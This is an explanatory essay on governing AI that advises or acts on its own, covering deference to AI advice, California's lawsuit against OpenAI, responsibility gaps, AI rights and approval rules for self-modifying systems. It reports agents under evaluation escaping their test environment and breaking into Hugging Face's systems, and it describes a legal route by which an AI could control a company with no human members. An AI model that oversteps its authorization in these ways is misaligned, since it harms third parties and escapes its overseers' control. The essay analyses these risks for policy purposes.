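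But Burnham was mainly warning about AI that improves itself without human direction. His first guardrail would help there, because it requires that people be able to step in. It would do less about a ministry that could step in at any time but never did. Such a ministry could satisfy all four guardrails while an AI made nearly all its decisions.

### When people always follow the advice

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever actually determines the decision. They were writing about managers and their subordinates, but their model fits a minister with an AI adviser well. Let E be the chance that the minister works out independently which option is best, and e the chance that the adviser does. If the minister trusts the adviser enough to follow a recommendation when there is nothing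 else to go on, the adviser determines a share of decisions equal to

(1 − E) × e

In a hypothetical example, a minister understands 60% of the questions, a human adviser understands 50%, and the minister follows the adviser in 20% of cases. Suppose an AI adviser understands 95%, and the minister, who now has little reason to study the files, understands 5%. The AI then determines about 90% of the decisions, although the law still gives the minister the right to make them.

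The model also explains why the minister stops studying. Let B be the value of the best option to the minister, and let α be the fraction of that value that the adviser's preferred option would bring. The gain from working out the answer independently is then

(1 − αe) × B

For a human adviser with α = 0.8 and e = 0.5, the gain is 60% of B. For an AI with α = 0.98 and e = 0.95, it is about 7% of B, and a busy minister would be right to spend the time on something else. But if α later fell, perhaps because a new version of the AI had slightly different goals, a minister who no longer checked would have no way of noticing.

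Overruling the AI on instinct wouldn't help. Suppose the AI is right in 98% of yes-or-no cases, an official is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 12% of cases, and the AI will be right in roughly five out of six of those. An official who always followed their own judgement would make five times as many mistakes as one who always deferred to the AI. But an official who always defers catches none of the AI's errors, so the decisions are the same as they would be without the official.

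A right that nobody uses can also become unusable. British monarchs can legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. A minister who rejected an AI's advice after twenty years of accepting it might face a similar crisis. Journalists would ask what information the minister had that the AI lacked, and the minister might have no good answer.

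Seeing what the system does is the part of oversight, of the four, that could survive this quite well, since an AI can keep complete records of its advice. Accountability would survive formally, because the minister would still have to answer to Parliament, whatever the courts decided about legal responsibility. Understanding would suffer most. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. The power to stop the system would depend on that understanding, because people rarely stop something that appears to be working.

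Deference doesn't always destroy oversight. Most patients follow their doctor's advice every time, and they are reasonably safe because other doctors can review the case, hospitals compare death rates and patients can go elsewhere. An institution that relied on AI could try to build similar checks. It could have officials decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendations, then compare the two. It could also plant recommendations it knows are wrong, as airports add fake images of weapons to luggage scans to test screeners. If officials approved 19 out of 20 planted errors, their approval of other recommendations would be very little evidence that those were sound.

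Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements on a larger scale, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed, although a person would have to judge whether the delegate was doing its job. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

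All of these checks require institutions to keep employing people who can do the work without AI, an expense competitors can avoid. The AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity wouldn't replace these checks, because the people running the power stations might be following its advice too. A pension office that practises working without its AI for a week each year could switch it off if necessary, but if the office had dismissed everyone who knows how to calculate a pension, it would have to stop paying pensions to do so.

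## Who answers when an AI acts on its own: California's suit against OpenAI

A minister who follows an AI's advice still signs the decision, but when an AI acts without anyone's instructions, it is less clear who should answer for the result. A court in San Francisco now has such a case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

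The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", a placeholder for people or firms that the state may name later. The agents aren't defendants, because nobody can sue a program under American law. They acted beyond human authority for a while, since nobody at OpenAI had permitted the break-in. But they ran on computers controlled by OpenAI, which the state can sue.

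### What California claims

Bonta makes two kinds of claim. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about how careful it was. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against a company's experiments.

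Both claims rely on the argument that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable". According to Bonta, OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. It had deliberately removed some protections for testing. In the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had got out of the test environment, and it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Ignoring the signs would be more serious than carelessly missing them, because it would mean that OpenAI knew about the danger and carried on.

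Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it, whereas a state that sues can ask a judge to order a company to hand over its records. Even if California loses, the suit may reveal more about how OpenAI tests its models than any voluntary assessment has.

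California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

For a company of OpenAI's size, that is trivial. The claim about misleading the public could cost far more, because a judge may count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for a very large number of misleading messages about pelvic implants. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties for what its staff wrote about safety than for what its agents did.

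The court orders could matter more than the money, since they could change how OpenAI tests its next models. Several California cities and counties have already used nuisance law ambitiously, suing companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. In 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million towards dealing with the paint. That paint was still on people's walls, whereas Bonta has to show that a test that ended in July is part of a continuing danger, which is presumably why he emphasizes the other incidents so much.

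OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point is a weak defence, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. It better supports applying the same rules to all of them.

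The case is at an early stage, and news outlets have not reported a ruling. On 22 November Bonta was still explaining in his newsletter why he had filed it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is one of several, including a suit by a coalition of advocacy groups against five AI companies to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) explains. These suits, like all lawsuits over past harm, work more slowly than a requirement to get approval before release.

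### AB 316 and what a plaintiff must still prove

In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a grieving customer about discounted fares. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

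California's legislature ruled out a similar defence in 2025 with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains.

AB 316 removes one defence, but it doesn't make AI companies liable for everything their systems do. Suppose a software firm's agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, and the clinic sues for negligence. The clinic must still prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused it a loss as a result. The firm may still present evidence that something else caused the deletion, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the clinic was partly at fault for keeping no backups.

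The AI's independence can therefore come back into the case as evidence about foreseeability. The firm can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do this. Both arguments could describe the same event, so judges will have to distinguish between them. For agents that break into computers, the second defence gets weaker with every incident. After the attack, OpenAI wrote that without sufficient safeguards its models can "find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems", as *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports.

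A smaller suit relies directly on AB 316. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the same break-in, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers people who *knowingly* access a system without permission or cause someone else to. AB 316 doesn't help LASST prove what OpenAI knew.

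LASST's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. They say OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later. If true, this is good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew the agents would enter another company's computers.

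LASST also has to show that the break-in injured LASST itself. It points to dozens of hours that its staff spent briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. This argument has some support, because California's highest court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Hugging Face would have a much simpler case but has not sued, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thinks there are "structural reasons" for that. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". As state attorney general, Bonta can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered a loss.

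### The responsibility gap

Bonta said at his press conference that he rejects "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Some philosophers think that blaming people is sometimes just as hard to justify. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it and can know how it will behave.
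2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its user can fully predict.
3. The machine isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody is responsible.

Matthias argued that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so even a careful maker can't promise that it won't do harm. He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and concluded that if nobody could fairly answer for the deaths these weapons caused, armies shouldn't use them.

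Most replies are objections to the first step. Someone who releases a tiger in a playground can't predict which child it will attack, but is obviously to blame for the injury, because they chose to release it and knew what kind of thing might happen. Similarly, an engineer who can't predict an agent's next action may still know that agents of this type sometimes break into computers. In negligence law, too, a plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Bonta's theory relies on the same reasoning, so he doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in particular.

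This reply closes most of the gap, but it doesn't help when the maker took every reasonable precaution and the harm was of a kind nobody had imagined. Such a case could be called an accident, like a healthy tree falling on a car, but a tree doesn't choose a target, and people who suffer what looks like a deliberate attack will want more than to be told they were unlucky.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" covers several things, each of which can fail separately. A person may deserve blame, owe an explanation to those affected, owe one to the public, or have a duty to prevent the next harm. A company can meet the last three obligations even if nobody there deserves blame. The law can also require compensation without fault, as it commonly does when a pet tiger escapes from a strong cage and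 injures someone. Such a rule for AI would go much further than AB 316.

Even after compensation, people may badly want to punish somebody when no one deserves it. John Danaher, who writes on the ethics of technology, called this the "retribution gap" in 2016. It may lead people to choose a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the employee who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

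One candidate to answer for an AI's actions is the person supervising it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation, while prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. She had reportedly been streaming a television show, so she bore some blame, but the company had designed the software and decided to put only one person in the car.

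Bonta avoids this by blaming OpenAI's "internal culture", which he says puts growth ahead of safety. An organisation can be at fault even when each employee's part was small and understandable. This is a sensible way to treat a large AI company, but it also benefits its executives, who may never have to explain their own decisions.

### After the system has rewritten itself

All these arguments become harder to apply when the system has changed itself several times. Suppose engineers can use each version to predict 90% of the important ways the next will behave, and that their errors accumulate. After ten rewrites, they could predict only about 35% of the latest version's behaviour from what they knew of the first. If people were responsible only for the particular actions they could predict, they would soon be responsible for little of what the system did.

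But the engineers' knowledge of the general danger doesn't shrink in the same way. A company that lets a system rewrite itself ten times without checking the changes knows that it no longer understands the result. It can therefore more easily foresee some kind of harm, even as the exact harm gets harder to predict. Each rewrite the company could have stopped is also another decision it can be held responsible for. The complaint against OpenAI cites recursive self-improvement as one reason safeguards are essential, so lawyers in a later case could use the complaint as evidence that the industry had been warned.

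Self-modification probably makes it harder to gather evidence more than it makes it harder to assign blame. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to connect the harm to something a person did or failed to do. That is difficult if old versions of the AI no longer exist or nobody knows when the fault appeared. An archive of old versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, would make this much easier. Roesner and Kohno could trace inherited faults to a flawed benchmark partly because they had set up the experiment themselves. A court investigating a commercial system would depend on whatever records the company had kept.

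One company may train a model, a second may change its scaffold, and a third may run it while it keeps rewriting itself. AB 316 covers all three, but each can argue that the others were more at fault. Suppose a court finds that the harm cost a business $10 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the modifier and 50% to the user. In an ordinary California negligence case over damaged property, the business can collect the whole financial loss from any of them. If the user and the modifier are bankrupt, the developer pays the full $10 million rather than its $2 million share. This protects the victim, though it may seem harsh to a developer that lost control of its model nine versions earlier.

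The gap is widest if the original developer took proper care, people lost the ability to stop the system through no fault of their own, and the harm came from a version nobody had seen. Courts might then find no one at fault. If lawmakers had made developers liable without fault, courts could still order the developer to pay, but only while it existed and had money.

### A company without members

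So far there has always been a company to answer for the AI. An AI with no owner would be much harder to hold to account, and one might expect that it could do little business. Under ordinary law it can't own anything, and when software agrees to a purchase, the contract binds the person or firm using it. In much of the United States this is true even if no human knew about the deal.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, found a possible way round this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. Its owners are called members, and an operating agreement sets out how it runs. Bayern's method has four steps:

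1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain AI decides.
3. The person transfers money, and perhaps the AI's own software and hardware, to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The AI would still not be a legal person, but it would control one. Through the company, it could rent computers, hire people and pay lawyers to defend its property in court. Under a model law that many states have used, a company with no members for 90 days in a row must dissolve. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. In case a court disagrees, he suggests setting up two companies that own each other. Each would then have a member, but no human would own either.

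Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Legislators wrote these laws assuming that companies have members, and he doubts that courts would let a gap in the wording create something so different. The model law gives him some support, since it defines an operating agreement as an agreement among the members. Bayern can reply that wills and trusts also keep binding people after their makers are gone. Scherer seems more likely to be right about how a judge would rule, but a judge would rule only if someone noticed the company and challenged it.

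Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that Bayern's method works and finds it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argues that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also thinks they would be hard to ban, because states compete for registration fees, a company can move its registration elsewhere, and governments often don't know who controls the companies registered with them. In 2025 the US Treasury made this last problem worse by exempting American companies from a rule that would have required them to report their owners.

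Banks are a better safeguard, because they normally have to identify a human who controls a business before they open an account for it. An AI could try to avoid this check by using cryptocurrency, or by paying someone to pose as the manager. A court could then question that person, though they might know almost nothing.

A company without members could still be held partly accountable. A court could order it to pay and could seize its assets, and whoever set it up might be liable for having done so. But once its money was gone, there might be nobody left to explain what had happened.

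### Giving AI rights of its own

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (not the Goldstein who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations) think the law should openly give some AIs rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make humans safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI can feel anything.

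The paper starts with a conflict between people and an AI whose goals differ from theirs. The AI has reason to fear that people will switch it off, and people have reason to fear that it will act first. The table gives invented payoffs for each side.

| This side's choice | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 from peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose peaceful trade is worth an extra *t* to each side. Peace then brings each side 3 + *t*, which is better than a surprise attack if *t* is greater than 2. Contracts make this trade possible, because each side can rely on the other's promises and begin with small deals. An AI that owns property also has something a court can take away.

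Trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If either side expects an attack, attacking first is still the better choice, since 1 is more than 0. The value of *t* may also fall. Salib and Goldstein point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because that party can concentrate on what it does best. This principle, called comparative advantage, shows that *t* is above zero but not that it is above 2. An AI that could make nearly everything for itself might gain more by taking people's land and power stations than by trading with them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger for institutions that no longer need people. The proposal would therefore work best while AI still depended on human suppliers and worst once it no longer did, which is when people would most need it.

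Pope Leo XIV raised a different objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Several legislatures and many experts have shared this concern. After the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", more than 150 specialists signed an open letter opposing the idea. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government bodies from granting legal personhood to AI. This law might not stop Bayern's method, because an LLC is already a legal person.

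Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant explained in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) how people could use an artificial person as a shield, having it take the risks while they took the profits. Suppose an AI that owns $1 million causes $50 million of damage. If the AI alone is liable, the victims recover 2% of their loss. The maker of a risky agent would therefore have a strong reason to declare it independent before anything went wrong.

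Salib and Goldstein can answer much of this. An AI could be liable alongside its maker, just as an employee and an employer can both be liable for the same accident. Lawmakers could also require an AI to carry insurance before it signs contracts. Whether personhood obscures human responsibility depends on which of these rules come with it, and companies would lobby for the weaker ones. The Pope's warning is therefore a reasonable prediction about politics, even though giving AIs rights doesn't require letting their makers escape liability. In the Hugging Face case, rights for the agents would have changed little, because they owned nothing a court could have taken and OpenAI would still have been the only party able to pay.

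A system that rewrites itself would make such rights harder to administer. It could pass its property to a successor and leave its debts with the old version, which it might then delete. Dishonest business owners do this with companies, and courts can make the new company pay if it is merely a continuation of the old one. Courts usually check whether the owners, managers and business are the same. An AI's successor might have different weights, a different scaffold and a different goal, and a court would have to decide whether it was still the same debtor.

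## Approving a system that keeps changing: medical devices, the EU AI Act and plans to pace AI

Unlike a court, a regulator can act before a product harms anyone, by requiring approval before sale. It must then decide whether the approval still holds when the product changes. Software changes often, and a program that learns can change without an engineer choosing each change. US medical device law and the EU's AI Act both have rules for such changes. In late 2026, companies and lawmakers also proposed rules for frontier AI, the most capable general models, which can change in ways that neither law was written for.

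### One application for many updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear or approve most moderate- or high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. If the manufacturer later changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This works for a hip implant that stays the same for years, but it works badly for software that reads scans, because the manufacturer could improve the software with new images every few weeks, while an application may take months.

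In December 2022 Congress gave makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA accepts it, the maker can later make the changes it describes without applying again. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the modifications. The maker lists specific changes, such as higher accuracy or support for another brand of scanner, and explains whether updates will install automatically.
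2. A modification protocol. This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test each update and release it, including the scores an update has to reach.
3. An impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The maker can't use the plan to release an update that fails its tests. It generally needs a new application for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, for a new intended use, or for rewriting the plan.

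The FDA had tried the idea before Congress wrote it into law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, a program that uses live heart ultrasound images to guide the user in moving the probe. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and in 98.8% of cases their images were good enough for a doctor to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The maker's application included a plan for future modifications. The FDA's rules for this type of device require the maker to state what size of change could threaten safety or effectiveness, and which measurements and pass marks it will use to test smaller changes. The maker could therefore improve the guidance under the plan, but it would need a new application for a version that diagnosed heart failure.

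A series of updates can make a device worse even if each one passes its test. Suppose a plan allows each version to score up to one percentage point below the last, because differences that small may be noise. A device that starts at 95% accuracy could fall to 85% after ten updates without failing a test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) call this "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally approved prevents it. Congress took a similar precaution when it barred makers from using a version changed under a plan as the baseline for clearing another device.

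### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that rank job applicants, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts. Before such a system is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which the provider can often carry out itself. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

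A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count. A hiring program could therefore adjust its rankings within documented limits as it processes more applications, but the provider would need a new assessment if the program began deciding whom to dismiss.

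Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Act has no equivalent rule for a system that modifies itself, so those duties presumably stay with the original provider.

The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human supervisors can understand the systems' limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Supervisors must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much, and the organisation using the system must assign supervision to people with the training and authority to do it. But training covers the system as it was at the time. If the program has since rewritten itself, a supervisor might still know how to stop it but have little idea when to do so.

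These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so no one has yet seen how well they work.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Computing is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much the modification changes what the model does. A small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards, and rewriting a scaffold requires no training.

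### When nobody can list the changes

Both laws depend on someone being able to describe the range of future changes before the product goes on sale. This is possible for some self-modifying systems. For example, the maker of a program that retrains itself every night on new scans can still state in advance what will change and how to test it.

Koch's distinction between a system's rules, its procedure for changing them and its standard for judging changes helps show where the FDA's plan would stop working. The plan covers changes to the rules, while the protocol fixes the procedure and the pass marks fix the standard. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its own tools but not its method of improvement, might just fit into a very broad plan. Hyperagents would not, because they rewrite the procedure, and a maker that changed its procedure would have to go back to the FDA. The plan would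 be meaningless for a system that could alter its own pass marks.

A maker could describe limits instead of changes. A hospital might accept a program that rewrites its scaffold in any way, provided that it never sends patient records outside the hospital and always passes a fixed set of 10,000 test cases. The first limit, like a price limit on an exchange, would hold through any rewrite. The second covers only what the cases measure, and the more harmful updates the test screens, the more likely it is to pass at least one. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful update in 20, and its errors are independent. If the maker submits two harmful updates by mistake, there is about a 10% chance that at least one passes. If a program generates 80 harmful updates, the chance is 98%. The FDA's approach was designed for makers that release a few updates, but a self-modifying program may try thousands.

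A general model raises a more basic difficulty because it has no single intended use. People use Claude for thousands of purposes, including building the next Claude. The FDA would not recognise that successor as an update to the old model, since it has new weights and nobody can list its abilities until it exists. The closest FDA equivalent is a new application for every generation, and most of the 2026 proposals move toward this.

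### A wait between generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a US law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

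If each generation must wait before it helps to build the next, the number of generations in a year can't exceed

365 / length of the wait in days

A 60-day wait allows about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the machines run. Training time would reduce the number further. In Chalmers's example, 49 generations that each improve by 10% produce a hundredfold gain. That would take at least eight years with 60-day waits and twelve with 90-day waits. But the wait does not limit how much each generation improves. If each model were twice as good as the last, seven generations would give more than a hundredfold gain, and their 60-day waits would total only 14 months.

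The company also doesn't stop work while it waits, because its researchers can go on using the previous model. A simple equation shows what difference this makes. Let A be the quality of the newest model, and suppose that progress depends on the quality of the model doing the research, which is always w days out of date:

dA/dt = k · A(t − w)

Here k is a constant that sets the speed of progress without a wait. The table shows how long A takes to double with and without a 60-day wait.

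| Doubling time without a wait | Doubling time with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|
| 365 days | 405 days |
| 90 days | 125 days |
| 30 days | 60 days |
| 10 days | 34 days |

If A doubles once a year, the wait makes little difference, because a 60-day-old model is nearly as good as the newest one. If A doubles every ten days, the wait more than triples the doubling time. The wait therefore slows an explosion much more than it slows today's research, but it doesn't stop the explosion, because A keeps doubling.

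More detailed forecasts also predict a modest delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence (ASI) using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait caused a 37-day delay. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. These estimates all rely on the same group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to gains above 10%, a company could release a series of models, each 9% better than the last, and roughly double its capabilities in eight steps without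 waiting. The remedy, as with medical devices, is to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the last model that went through the waiting period.

Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait of its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competition and pressure from investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that six 14-day waits would add 84 days if six more generations separate a runaway loop from the point where people lose control. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

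A wait can be useful for more than delaying dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland's modelling suggests that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. But during the postponement Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. The length of a wait should depend partly on how long security work and evaluations take. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, so a similar evaluation would fit into 90 days but not 60.

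### Who decides, and who can enforce it

Amodei's proposed law would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could use a defined administrative process to block either activity if the risk to the public were unacceptable. That would give an agency more power over unreleased products than the FDA usually has.

Congress has several AI bills to consider, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally.

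The SAFE draft goes further on self-improvement than the others. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what they put into development, or maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

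Under the SAFE draft, the government could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months. Even if every company voluntarily waited 60 to 90 days between AI generations, each could go through six to nine of them in that time.

California may move sooner. On 7 December 2026, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 27, introduced the same day, would impose a waiting period from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the wait would start when the developer last changed the model's weights. During the wait, the developer could test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill leaves the length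 of the wait blank. It would also cap the share of a company's computing that goes into frontier research. Lifland and colleagues expect this cap to slow progress sooner than the wait would.

SB 27 counts the wait from the last change to a model's weights, so a model that learned continuously would restart the clock every day, and its developer could never use it for frontier research. Once the wait was over, however, a model with frozen weights could rewrite its scaffold any number of times, which is how the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself. SB 27 also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues warn that training methods are improving so fast that a new model below this limit could outperform the older, larger models a company is allowed to use.

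A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) is more specific about who would decide. Its plan, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, always requires a person to sign off before an AI creates a successor or a company promotes one to take over. Automatic monitors could freeze the work at any time, but only a person on an external review panel could lift the freeze. In 2012, by contrast, the people who had to decide whether to disconnect Knight Capital's trading system were the ones with customers waiting.

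| Plan | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legal wait | Training a much stronger model | Law sets the wait, an agency can extend it | Government can block training or use |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Training a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | None from outside |
| Anthropic's conditional pause | Other leading developers verifiably pause | Not settled | Depends on an agreement |
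| MONITOR Act | Release | Commerce Department regulator | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal or external use, or growth above a limit | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Halts, civil penalties, liability |
| SB 27 | A change to the weights | Law sets the wait, a state agency can add limits | Fines sought by the attorney general |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Creating or promoting a successor | A person signs off, an external panel lifts freezes | Would need a new government body |

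### Thresholds for self-improvement

Every plan in the table needs a line between ordinary AI development and development that should trigger a response. For years, companies have used models to filter data and speed up calculations, and nobody proposes a 60-day wait for that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches RSI initiative* notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The nonprofit has an $875,000 grant to work on this with developers, evaluators and governments. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to define risk thresholds that someone can act on and to settle who should be told when a system crosses one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which configurations of AI systems call for stronger safeguards.

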